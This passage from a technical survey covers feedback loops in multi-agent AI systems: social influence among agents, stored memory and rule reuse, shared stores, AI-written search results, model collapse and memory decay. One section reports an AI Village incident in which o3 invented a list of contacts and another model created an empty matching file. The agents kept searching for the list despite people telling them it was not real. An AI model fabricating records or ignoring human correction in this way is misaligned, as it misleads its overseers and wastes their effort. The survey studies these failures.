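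These experiments isolate the effect of group size well, but the game is very simple. All agents in a group use the same model, any two can meet, and agreement is the only way to score. When the agents could add short explanations to their choices, neutral groups still became biased, and the bias increased with group size. Flint and colleagues have not yet confirmed that reversals also occur in that version.

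### A social network with little influence

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found almost no sign of message loops taking hold on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Moltbook had about 2.6 million registered agents by February 2026, which would seem to favor such loops.

The first analysis covered posts across the whole site. After the first few days, the average embedding of a day's posts hardly changed, while individual posts stayed very different from one another. Phrases kept appearing and disappearing at a steady rate. Each post's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours rose for about three days and then levelled off, so posts did not keep clustering more tightly. The stable average is weak evidence, because averaging tens of thousands of posts would hide most changes by individual agents. The lasting differences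 between posts are more informative, and they are evidence against a collapse of the whole site.

Li, Li and Zhou then tested whether agents respond to votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten and, in each group, picked the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest. If the agent learned from the votes, its next ten posts should be closer in meaning to the popular posts and further from the unpopular ones. On average, the agents' posts moved in neither direction. The results looked almost the same when they shuffled the scores at random.

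Comments had just as little effect. The researchers compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on, and the change in similarity was about the same for randomly chosen posts that the agent hadn't commented on. Influence didn't build up around a lasting group of leaders either, and the most prominent agents changed from day to day.

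Li, Li and Zhou attribute this to inertia, meaning that an agent's posts seem to depend on its model or initial prompt and not on its social contacts. A simpler explanation may be that agents don't see the feedback, since a vote or comment can affect a later post only if it is in the agent's context when it writes that post. If agents start each post with a fresh context, or never look up their scores, even a highly responsive model would show no adaptation. The tests show that influence rarely carries over from one post to the next, but they don't rule out influence between agents altogether, because they leave out replies within a thread, where one agent's text is most likely to be in another's context.

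### Why the settings give different results

The results from Moltbook and from Kong and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions do. In both settings, agents stayed fairly close to where they started. On Moltbook, the meaning of an agent's posts changed only modestly between the first and second half of its history, and the most active agents changed least. Li, Li and Zhou call this inertia, while Kong and colleagues count a similar plateau as part of semantic collapse. A site can remain diverse even if each agent covers a narrow range, as long as the ranges differ.

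They are more likely to differ on Moltbook, where agents have different prompts and can react to outside events. In the closed conversations, three copies of one model started from nearly identical instructions and received no outside information. This contrast resembles the one between models that train only on one another's outputs and models that also have private data. In iterated learning, too, if events in the world affect what learners talk about, the chain's end state reflects those events as well as the prior.

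Inserting unrelated text every 30 rounds didn't have this effect in Kong and colleagues' experiment, but the text was a poor substitute for real outside input. It was the same kind of interruption each time, gave the agents nothing to act on, and never entered their long-term memory directly. An agent that has to answer a customer or repair a fault receives new information that is relevant to its next message and corrects its mistakes.

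Incentives also differ. The naming game rewards agreement directly, and large groups usually reach it. Kong and colleagues' agents had no reward, and votes on Moltbook have no evident consequences for the agents that receive them. Automated markets and negotiations are closer to the naming game, since their agents gain or lose by how they respond to one another.

Operators therefore first need to know which messages reach which agents' contexts, and for how long. On Moltbook, earlier posts collectively appear to have almost no influence on later ones. That could change, even with the same models, if the agents' software began saving popular posts and comments to memory and retrieving them before each new post.

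## Loops through stored memory and shared records

Many agents keep records of past tasks outside the model and search them before starting a new one. For example, an agent that handles refund requests might retrieve the four most similar past cases, handle the new request the same way, and save it as another case. The agent then retrieves that case too when the next similar request arrives. Clearing the agent's context would end a loop through messages, but this loop would continue because the records are stored outside the context.

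### How an agent follows its own records

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent's tendency to repeat the output of a similar stored case "experience-following". This makes memory useful, since good cases lead to more good cases, but it reproduces bad ones equally well.

Suppose an agent retrieves one record per task. It answers correctly 90% of the time if the record is correct and 10% of the time if the record is wrong. When a share p of the records is correct, the chance of a correct answer is

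0.1 + 0.8p

This has the form of the scalar model, with an influence of 0.8. If the agent saves every answer, the share of correct records settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 50%, even if every record was correct at the start. The decline is slow because each new record is a smaller share of the store than the one before. After 2,300 tasks, a store that began with 100 correct records is still just over three quarters correct on average.

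Filtering what an agent saves changes the accuracy at which the loop settles. An agent that saves only correct answers stays at 90%. If it also saves half of the wrong ones, accuracy settles at 82%.

Xiong and colleagues tested real filters on three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini.

| Agent | Task | Test cases | Initial records | Records retrieved per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Write code that answers questions about health records | 2,392 | 100 | 4 |
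| AgentDriver | Predict a car's path over three seconds | 2,000 | 180 | 1 |
| CIC-IoT Agent | Identify types of attack in network traffic | 1,200 | 100 | 3 |

The study compared four rules for adding records to an agent's memory. One kept the initial memory fixed, and another saved everything. A coarse rule used a language model to judge whether each output should be saved. A strict rule checked each output against the known answer, to simulate a careful human reviewer. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent got right.

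| Admission rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Save everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Coarse | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing. For the third, the differences among the top three rows are small enough that chance could easily produce them in 1,200 cases. The coarse rule greatly improved the health-record agent, but the driving agent did worse with it than with a fixed memory.

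The strict rule did best everywhere, but each of its checks uses the correct answer. So besides filtering, the rule brings outside information into the loop, much as anchor data does in training. A deployed agent could match these results only if a person or a test could verify its work.

As evidence of experience-following, Xiong and colleagues found that the more a task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. That alone is weak evidence, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. In a more convincing experiment, they gave the driving agent the same retrieved cases but replaced the stored paths with correct ones, and its success rate was higher from the start. Under the save-everything and coarse rules, this advantage grew during the run, as it would if errors were building up in the store. Under the strict rule, it shrank, and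 after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own records.

### When deletion helps and when it hurts

Agents can also remove records after saving them, and Xiong and colleagues tried three rules for this. Periodic deletion removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved in a recent period. History-based deletion waits until the agent has used a record several times, then removes it if the resulting outputs had a low average score. The combined rule applies both tests. (The paper's formula for it removes a record only if it fails both, but the combined rule left the smallest stores, so the agents probably removed records that failed either one.)

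The same evaluator decided what to admit and scored the outputs for history-based deletion. Each entry below gives the success rate and then the final number of records.

| Evaluator | Deletion | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | None | 31.4%; 1,881 | 37.0%; 1,161 | 60.7%; 1,083 |
| Coarse | Periodic | 30.3%; 379 | 36.4%; 426 | 59.6%; 163 |
| Coarse | History-based | 32.0%; 1,818 | 34.0%; 1,019 | 53.1%; 1,115 |
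| Coarse | Combined | 29.5%; 377 | 35.6%; 372 | 53.8%; 160 |
| Strict | None | 38.9%; 1,012 | 50.9%; 1,178 | 63.3%; 860 |
| Strict | Periodic | 39.0%; 302 | 50.9%; 467 | 61.8%; 148 |
| Strict | History-based | 42.7%; 784 | 51.8%; 846 | 67.7%; 755 |
| Strict | Combined | 42.9%; 248 | 49.8%; 323 | 63.5%; 82 |

Periodic deletion shrank the memory stores by 60% to 85% and never lowered the agents' performance by more than two percentage points. Most records were therefore redundant, although deleting them did little to improve the agents.

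History-based deletion with the strict evaluator helped all three. Some records look relevant to a task but are poor guides to it, a problem the paper calls "misaligned experience replay". For instance, the record of a correctly handled refund request can mislead an agent if a new request closely resembles it but falls under a different policy. Scoring later uses of the record can catch this, but the admission check can't because it covers only the original case.

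With the coarse evaluator, the same rule lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. The store was slightly larger than without deletion, so the drop must have come from worse records rather than fewer records. Xiong and colleagues explain that the language model had too little knowledge of the task and sometimes removed useful examples.

Random misjudgments are unlikely to account for such a large fall. Suppose good records lead to correct answers 90% of the time and bad records 10% of the time, and the evaluator is wrong about 40% of answers at random. Good records would still score 58% and bad ones 42%, so deletion would remove more of the bad ones. Systematic misjudgments are more dangerous. An evaluator that consistently favors a familiar but wrong answer gives high scores to the records that produce it and low scores to those that produce the right one. It then admits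 more of the same wrong answers, which the agent copies.

Xiong and colleagues also reordered the tasks so that the health-record and driving agents met three kinds of task one after another. Performance generally stayed close to what it was without the reordering. For the health-record agent, however, history-based deletion alone did worse than the combined rule, possibly because a record keeps its good average from earlier tasks, whereas periodic deletion removes a record once the agent stops retrieving it.

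### Rules that return after deletion

Some agents also save lessons drawn from their cases, such as rules, summaries and strategies. These are shorter and easier to apply than full records, but writing them can introduce errors even when every record is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without memory. The model still solved all 19 when it wrote its lessons in a single pass, but when it revised them after each puzzle, it solved only 53% by the tenth round.

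The researchers had chosen the 19 puzzles because the model had a perfect score on them, so a larger repeat with 33 puzzles gives a better estimate of the loss in accuracy. Over ten runs, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of revision. The loop is very short because the model reads its old lessons whenever it writes new ones, without having to act in the world in between. Zhang and colleagues found that the model grouped unrelated puzzles together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied.

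More capable models didn't avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues let four of them manage their own memory over 400 steps, and each improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 started at 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 ended at 48%, above its 40% without memory, although the paper describes every model as ending at or below its starting level. Measuring the decline from each model's best score exaggerates it, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

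A faulty lesson can also return after it is deleted, through the records of what the agent did while following it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this "error reproduction". Suppose the refund agent's first case involves a large sum and needs a manager's approval. The agent saves the rule "get approval before any refund" and follows it for small refunds too. These requests succeed, so its records now show approval before every successful refund. If an engineer deletes the rule, the agent writes it again the next time it draws lessons from its records, because those records, though accurate, don't show what happens without approval.

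After an engineer deletes a faulty rule from an agent's memory, the fault can return if the agent reads records made under that rule, derives a faulty rule from them, and saves it. The chance of this in any one round is the product of the probabilities of the three steps. If these are 50%, 40% and 50%, the chance is 10% a round, and the chance that the fault returns at least once over 20 independent rounds is 88%. Deleting the rule doesn't lower the first probability, because the records remain. An engineer could lower it by leaving those records out when the agent derives new rules, or could screen the new rules before the agent saves them.

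Evidence that this happens in practice is still indirect. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the success rate of tasks that retrieved it was at least five percentage points lower than that of tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they studied, rules derived from records made under a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, since any rule used mainly on them will look harmful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as proof of causation.

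Evidence is mixed even for the first step, in which a faulty rule leads to worse actions. In a test on 30 tasks using everyday apps, a model succeeded on 23% without any rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately incorrect ones. With the incorrect rules, it completed about one task fewer than with none.

### Keeping the records and discarding the rules

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps records of what the agent did and whether it succeeded. When a new task arrives, the agent can write guidance for it from similar records, and it discards the guidance afterwards. The agent chooses whether to read the records as they are, extract action patterns from successes, build a broader strategy from successes, or write warnings based on failures.

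To choose a mode, the agent looks up to ten similar past tasks and usually picks the mode with the highest score:

score = average reward + 0.5 √(ln N / n)

N is the number of past tasks consulted, and n is how many of them used that mode. A success earns a reward of 1, minus 0.05 if the agent made an extra model call to write guidance. The average gives more weight to closer and more recent tasks. The square-root term raises the score of modes the agent has rarely tried. If the ten tasks count equally and two of them used warnings and succeeded, warnings score 0.95 + 0.54 = 1.49. A strategy that succeeded in three of four tasks scores 0.70 + 0.38 = 1.08.

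Wang and colleagues tested three models on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld). After ten rounds of training, Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks on average. Keeping and retrieving only the records gave 53.5%, only the rules 49.0%, and both 49.3%. Reflexion, an earlier method in which agents write reflections on their attempts, reached 52.9%.

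Anti-Persistence scored highest in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. With Gemma-4-31B-it, Reflexion was slightly better on the household tasks (98.0% to 97.3%), and keeping both records and rules was better on the science tasks (56.3% to 54.1%). Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. Anti-Persistence's advantage over keeping only the records averaged about 8 points with each of the other two models and 3 with Gemma. It also used the fewest model calls per task, but only 2% fewer than keeping only the records.

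In the clearest comparison, the only difference was whether guidance was saved or discarded after use. Discarding it raised success in all four settings, by between 3 and 28 points. This doesn't show that error reproduction caused the difference, because poor rules can also do harm when an agent just retrieves them again. In another test, having GPT-5.5 screen rules before they were saved raised the success of an agent that relied on saved rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding a fixed set of the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Since the set never changed, the fall must have come at least partly from the rules' direct effect on the agent.

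Anti-Persistence does not break the longer loop through the case records. The refund agent would discard its guidance about approval after each case, but the record would still show that it had sought approval, so the next guidance could contain the same mistake. To break the loop, the agent would need a record of a small refund that succeeded without approval, but it might never produce one by following its own guidance.

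Keeping raw records isn't sufficient either, because it protects an agent from mistakes in summarizing but not from copying its own errors. Zhang and colleagues found that raw records often worked as well as the lessons drawn from them, or better, but many of those records came from correct solutions. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, three agents saved everything as raw records, and two of them did worse than with a fixed memory.

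### When many agents use one store

In all the experiments so far, a single agent learned from its own store. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) analyses an execution memory that several worker agents share. In its simplest case, the average error V changes by

V_{t+1} = (1 − γ)V_t + ν

where γ is now the share of the error that the agents correct in each round, and ν is the error added by harmful entries that nobody screens. The error settles at ν/γ. In the earlier example with one record per task, γ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1, which again gives an error rate of 50%.

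By this calculation, ten equally reliable agents have the same average error whether they share one store or each keep their own. But sharing can spread an unreliable agent's mistakes to reliable ones, and it may lead all the agents to make the same mistake at once. It can also help, since one agent's correct record becomes available to the rest.

A bias in one agent's stored answers doesn't always pass to another agent that reads them. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had one agent fill a store with answers chosen by an evaluator that favored long ones. A second agent that read the store also wrote longer answers when it ran on an older DeepSeek model, but not when it ran on a newer DeepSeek model or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for citing authorities didn't pass between agents in any of 15 controlled runs. The study was small, and it shows only one step of a shared loop because the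 second agent never wrote back to the store.

In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) had three models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral read from and add to a shared store of text. The store began with 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the store, gave 40 one-sentence answers to a question about Bitcoin's future, and added one of them to the store. By the end, about 90% of the store was model-written. A measure of the distance between the models' average answers fell from over 20 to about 5, and each model's own answers also became less varied. In the last round, all three models wrote that Bitcoin was "facing market volatility and security concerns".

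Some of this convergence would probably have happened without a loop. Each model read only ten posts in the first round, so the models may have disagreed partly because they read different posts. By the last round each read about a hundred, and two random samples of that size are much more alike. Running the experiment with 200 human posts would show how much of the convergence came from the models' own text. The result also comes from one run on one topic, in which people added nothing after the start.

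### AI-written text in search results

The web is the largest store that agents share. Many AI systems search it before answering, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, tested what happens when a model retrieves articles based on its own answers. In each round of their most realistic simulation, a model answered a question ten times using passages retrieved from a pool of web pages. It then expanded one answer into an article and added it to the pool.

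The researchers ran this simulation for up to 30 rounds on 742 questions that ask for named things, such as the best streamers or restaurants. In the first round, all ten answers named exactly the same things for 7% of the questions. By the end, they did so for 74%. Repeating a simulation could lead to different names, so the final answer depended partly on chance. Answers didn't become uniform in this way when no self-written articles were added.

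A single article could have a large effect because the models were more likely to cite their own writing. In one analysis, they cited 39% of self-written articles, 9% of other AI-written pages and 7% of human-written pages. Self-written articles answered the question more directly, but the models still cited them more often than pages that a model rated equally relevant, direct and well organized (38% to 13%).

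This is a single-agent result, since each model read only its own articles. The low citation rate for other AI-written pages suggests the effect might be much weaker between different models, though Druck and Smith didn't test that. But huge numbers of people use the same few models, and an article one user publishes from a model's answer can reach the same model when it answers another user. Copies of one model could then form a population in which every member favours the others' text.

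*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much AI-written text these systems cite. It submitted 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to four AI search services and ran an AI-text detector on the cited pages. About 16% of the unique sources across the four services appeared to be AI-written, with the highest share in answers about the environment.

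Druck and Smith's figure, which covers only ChatGPT in June 2026, is far higher, at 42.7%. They used a different detector and counted pages that it labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing. They work for Graphite, a search-marketing firm. Most of their questions asked for comparisons of products, businesses and the like, which attract marketing content. For their more general questions, the figure was 27.5%. The audit's queries are closer to questions where a wrong answer matters. Neither figure measures how often a model cites its own writing, which is what drove the collapse in the simulations.

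Search can also magnify the share of AI text. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) added AI-written pages to the results for 1,000 queries until they made up 67% of the pool. At that point, AI pages filled about 80% of the top ten results, while the accuracy of the final answers stayed near 70%. The AI pages combined information from the human pages, included keywords chosen to rank well, and were correct more often (67% to 52%), which helps explain both results. They drew only on the original pages, so the experiment tested a single round of reuse, not a loop. Accuracy might not stay steady if later pages drew mainly on earlier AI pages.

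### Drift without an initial error

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a kind of drift that can also start without a mistake. In "shared-understanding drift", agents adapt to one another's use of words, files and conventions until these no longer match the facts or the task that people set.

For example, several support agents might share a case log in which "resolved" means that the customer has confirmed a fix. One agent marks a case as resolved when the customer says thanks and leaves. Another finds that case in the log and does the same for a customer who has stopped replying. Later agents mark cases as resolved once they have sent an answer. Each agent stretches the label only slightly, but it no longer shows whether the problem was fixed, so an agent that uses it to select past successes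 would also learn from failures.

Reid and colleagues' main example began with a clear error, so it doesn't show drift of this kind. In the AI Village, a public experiment where models from several companies share a chat and files, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

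The case shows how a shared store can make a false claim seem authoritative. A message from o3 was recognizably one agent's claim, but a file didn't show who had made it or why. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling shared files with their origin, regularly checking facts and terms against an outside source, and defining key terms in the task instructions. Definitions and outside checks would also help with a label such as "resolved", where no single entry looks wrong. The Village eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading false information, which stopped it from adding new files, but a ban doesn't remove existing ones.

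## Memory decay and how much of the past to keep

A faulty record can do harm for as long as agents read it, so an obvious remedy is memory decay, which means giving stored data less weight, or deleting it, as it ages or goes unused. In the simplest form, exponential decay, a record k rounds old gets weight γ^k, where γ is now a decay factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a record's weight falls to 35% after ten rounds and to 0.5% after fifty. The weights of all records add up to 1/(1 − γ), called the effective window, which is ten rounds at γ = 0.9 and two at γ = 0.5.

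### Fast forgetting and over-correction

Suppose an agent's forecast m is the weighted average of every figure y that it has read from a sales feed:

m_t = (1 − γ)(y_t + γy_{t−1} + γ²y_{t−2} + …)

Everything after the first term adds up to γm_{t−1}, so

m_t = γm_{t−1} + (1 − γ)y_t = m_{t−1} + (1 − γ)(y_t − m_{t−1})

Each round, the agent closes a fraction 1 − γ of the gap between its forecast and the new figure. Its update rate α in the scalar model is therefore 1 − γ, and an agent that forgets faster also reacts more strongly to the latest data. If W is the effective window, the loop settles when the collective influence L satisfies

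1 − 2W < L < 1

The thirty road-forecasting agents with L = −3 therefore need a window of more than two rounds for their forecasts to settle. At γ = 0.4 the window is too short, and each swing is 40% larger than the last. A longer memory, like any slower updating, can't stabilize a loop with L above 1.

An agent that never forgets gives all rounds equal weight, so its update rate in round t shrinks as 1/t. Any loop with L below 1 still settles, but it can take extremely long. After 100 rounds, the nine agents with L = 0.9 have reached only about 470 on their way to 1,000, and halving the remaining distance takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds. The delay helps here because customers want only 100 units, but the agents would be just as slow to follow a real change in demand.

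### What age says about a record

The best window depends on the source of the drift. When the drift is exogenous, the newest data are the most relevant because they describe the current world, but when it is endogenous, the agents have influenced the newest data most.

Suppose a store gains the same number of records in each of ten rounds, and the share of new records written by agents rises steadily from 0% in the first round to 90% in the last. Real demand also rises by 10 units a round. The table shows what an agent gets from the store under different weights.

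| Weights | Average age of data, in rounds | Lag behind real demand | Agent-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.5 | 45 units | 45% |
| γ = 0.9 | 3.6 | 36 units | 54% |
| γ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 units | 80% |

In this example, the average age of the data determines both the lag and the agent-written share, so any change to γ that improves one worsens the other.

### Keeping old training data

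Developers make the same choice when they retrain a model. Replacing all earlier data with the latest model's outputs corresponds to γ = 0, and keeping everything corresponds to γ = 1. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, using language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. They trained the first model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a dataset as large as the original, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it, and they trained the next model from scratch on the result.

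Each generation of models predicted the original stories less well than the last when new stories replaced the old ones, but did as well or better when the new stories were added to the old ones. Accumulation also makes the dataset larger, but size alone didn't explain the result, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when they trained on equally large datasets written entirely by the previous model.

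GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare cases in human writing. Accumulation also worked less well for a model that generated faces. The model's error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared from the images.

For linear regression, the difference has an exact formula. If E is the first model's expected squared error, the error after n generations is

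- nE when new data replace old data
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)E when data accumulate, which is always below 1.65E

After ten generations, the error is 10E if new data replace the old data and 1.55E if they accumulate. Each generation's data contain fresh random noise, which adds α²E to the error if the developer updates at rate α. With replacement, α is 1, so each generation adds E. With accumulation, generation i supplies 1/i of the data, so α is 1/i and its noise adds only E/i².

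The same reasoning applies to exponential decay, where each generation eventually adds (1 − γ)²E. At γ = 0.9 this is only 1% of E, but it never shrinks, so the error grows without limit. Without new real data, a fixed rate of forgetting only postpones collapse.

Later work has qualified the case for accumulation. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that accumulation keeps a broad class of smooth models accurate even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. This requires the number of samples per generation to rise with the number of generations, but only very slowly. They also constructed models for which accumulation fails. In one example, the first generation fits the real distribution extremely well, but the second has a fixed chance of fitting it badly, even though all the original data remain in the training set. They think neural networks mostly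 meet their smoothness conditions, at least approximately, so these failures may be rare in practice.

Researchers also disagree about whether the share of real data has to stay above some minimum. *Position* (2025) argues that a lasting share of real data is enough to prevent ever-growing error but isn't necessary, since accumulating data can also prevent it. *Model non-collapse* (2025) studies the simpler task of estimating how common each category is. If every batch contains at least a fixed share of real samples, collapse doesn't occur under any accepted definition. If synthetic data eventually crowd out real data, accuracy improves more slowly as the dataset grows. *Preventing Model Collapse* concludes that prevention takes more human data than earlier work implied. Developers who want their models to keep improving therefore need more than an archive of old data.

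### Averaging over recent rounds

Old data also help when a deployed model changes people's behaviour. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, studied retraining on a mixture of snapshots, which are the datasets produced by successive deployed models. Their condition for convergence uses the ratio

r = √ε · M / c

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model's predictions, M is the steepest slope of the loss, and c is its curvature. Retraining on the latest snapshot converges if r is below 1, and they proved that it can fail above 1. With an equal mixture of the last two snapshots, the threshold rises to 2/√3, or about 1.155, provided that deployment changes the mix of inputs only slightly.

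In the scalar model, if agents forecast the average of the last n rounds, the loop settles when L is between −n and 1. Using two rounds instead of one moves the lower limit from −1 to −2 but doesn't change the upper limit. Averaging over enough rounds therefore stops over-correction but not runaway growth. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes bounded predictions, so a forecast stuck at its upper bound counts as converged.

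Longer averages also have a general limit. Khorsandi and colleagues constructed a problem in which no weighting of past snapshots can reduce the error to less than ρ/2 times its previous value per round, where ρ is the ratio εβ/γ from the original retraining theorem. When ρ is 2 or more, no use of old snapshots can guarantee convergence.

They also simulated a lender that retrains on applicants who respond to its model. When the model rejected an applicant, the simulation redrew the features the applicant could change. They measured how much a model's loss changed after applicants responded to it. Training on two snapshots instead of one cut this change by nearly half in the early rounds, and some advantage remained after 50 rounds. Four snapshots did better still, but the gains then diminished, and training on half of all snapshots worked about as well as training on all of them. Storage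 and training time rise in proportion to the number of snapshots used, so a lender would have little reason to keep everything. However, the applicants' underlying characteristics never changed in the simulation, so old snapshots couldn't become outdated.

### Forgetting in agent memory

Designers of agent memory usually start from the opposite problem, which is that old facts go out of date. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, gave each memory a strength v that falls with its age a in days:

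v = v_0 · exp(−λa^b), with λ = 0.1 · exp(−μI)

Here, I is the memory's importance, which depends on its relevance to recent conversation, how often the agent has used it and how new it is. The constant μ sets how much importance slows the decay. Important memories go into a long-term layer with b = 0.8 and the rest into a short-term layer with b = 1.2. Before any adjustment for importance, the half-life is about 11 days in the long-term layer and 5 days in the short-term layer. Using a memory strengthens it again, and the system deletes memories that become too weak or go unused for too long.

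In a simulated 30-day interaction, FadeMem retained 82.1% of critical facts using 55% of the storage, while Mem0, a widely used memory system, retained 78.4% using 100%. On questions that required combining several facts from long conversations, FadeMem's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 29.4, compared with 28.4 for Mem0. The storage savings are useful, but the better answers may not come from decay. When the researchers stopped FadeMem from merging related memories, its F1 score fell to 13.6. They didn't report results for a version with merging and both memory layers but no decay.

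Decay by use could also strengthen a feedback loop. Suppose memories lose 10% of their strength each day, and each use restores a fifth of the missing strength. A wrong record the agent retrieves every day settles at a strength of about 0.7, while a correct one it never retrieves falls to 0.04 in a month. Experience-following then adds copies of the wrong record. FadeMem weakens this effect by giving less reinforcement to memories the agent has used often recently, but its formula doesn't depend on whether the use led to a good result.

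Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, made decay depend on the type of fact, since a user's profession may stay the same for years while a meeting room changes daily. They named their system ScrubJay-MEM after a bird that recovers perishable food before it rots. A memory's usefulness is

U = V · exp(−π · age/τ)

where V is its initial value, π its perishability and τ the period over which it should be useful. A language model estimates π and τ when it stores the memory. With τ at ten days, a stable fact with π = 0.05 keeps 90% of its value after 20 days, and a passing detail with π = 0.9 keeps 17%.

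With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, this system scored 61.6 on questions about the order of events in long stories, compared with 58.9 for Mem0. With a larger model, Qwen3 30B, it scored 72.8, below the 78.7 of an ordinary similarity search. Decay also lowered performance on tasks where the model needed to see both the old and the new version of a fact.

The evidence that the type of fact matters is weak. Bhandari and colleagues wrote 1,320 questions about facts of different ages and reported a "generalization gap", defined as accuracy after a short interval plus accuracy after a long one, minus twice the accuracy after a medium one. The gap was 0.108 with decay and 0.019 without, and they count the larger gap as a success. But a positive gap means accuracy was lower at the medium interval than the average of the other two. Unless the formula has the wrong sign, decay made that shortfall worse.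 Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 37.1% with decay and 35.8% without.

Adding each memory's age to the prompt, with instructions about which types of fact expire, was simpler and worked better on the same questions. A language model answering from the retrieved memories was right 62.7% of the time without this information and 67.2% with it. The model could use the ages to determine whether an old fact still applied, and no memories had to be deleted.

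### When the system forgets the wrong thing

Deletion can't be undone if no other copy exists, so its value depends on how well the system recognizes outdated facts. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, tested this with questions that each came with about ten stored statements, some outdated. When the outdated statements were labeled perfectly, deleting them raised accuracy by 19 points for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 23 for Claude Sonnet 5. Vinayaka then replaced a growing share of the labels with random wrong ones. With about half the labels wrong, deletion lowered accuracy by about 18 points in all three models. Deletion broke even somewhere between 67% and 76% correct labels.

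Wrongly deleting current facts did more harm than wrongly keeping outdated ones in a test with Claude Haiku 4.5. Vinayaka introduced one kind of error at a time, at a rate of 40%. Compared with no deletion, accuracy was 11 points higher when the system wrongly kept outdated facts and 3 points lower when it wrongly deleted current ones, though the 3-point drop was small enough to be chance. If an outdated statement stays in the context, the model may still work out which version is current, but it can't use a current statement that has been deleted.

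Keeping every statement and labelling it current or outdated also lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy, by 12 points, when many labels were wrong, because the model followed the labels to the wrong statement. The best rule in the study chose between deleting and keeping everything unlabelled, based on which had done better on a separate set of questions with similar label errors. It reached 65.5% accuracy, against 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for never deleting.

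Random errors are probably a mild test for agents in a feedback loop, where an evaluator's mistakes can be systematic. The loop also makes each wrong deletion more harmful, because the agent's next answer may enter memory in place of the correct fact.

The studies that favour keeping old data and those that favour forgetting mostly tested different conditions.

| Study | Do outputs return as inputs? | Does the outside world change? | What helped |
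|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Yes | No | Keeping all earlier data |
| Khorsandi and colleagues | Yes | No | Averaging over more snapshots |
| *FadeMem* | No | Yes | Decay combined with merging |
| Bhandari and colleagues | No | Yes | Decay by type, with a small model |
| Vinayaka | No | Yes | Deletion, if the labels were reliable |

None of the five studies measured the trade-off between keeping old data that may be out of date and relying on new data that the agents have influenced. In the first two, old data couldn't go out of date, and in the other three, the agents' answers never entered the memory. Xiong and colleagues' experiment with reordered tasks came closer, but the correct answer to each task stayed the same. A direct test would change some facts partway through a run in which agents also write to the memory. It could then measure, for each decay rate, how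 long outdated answers last and how far the agents' own errors spread.

### Decay by provenance

Age is a poor basis for weighting records because a fresh report from the world and a fresh copy of an agent's opinion are equally recent. The alternative is to weight records by provenance, meaning where they came from. In the ten-round example, suppose the agent keeps γ = 0.5 but gives agent-written records only a tenth of their usual weight. Their share of the mix falls from 80% to 29%, while the lag behind real demand grows only from 10 units to 16. With decay by age alone, a mix with a 16-unit lag would be 74% agent-written. The drawback of weighting by provenance is a noisier average, because fewer records carry most of the weight.

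He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, worked out the best weights for a developer who collects new real data in every round, mixes them with the previous model's outputs, and then discards both. If k is the ratio of real to synthetic samples, the best total weight for the real data is

w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

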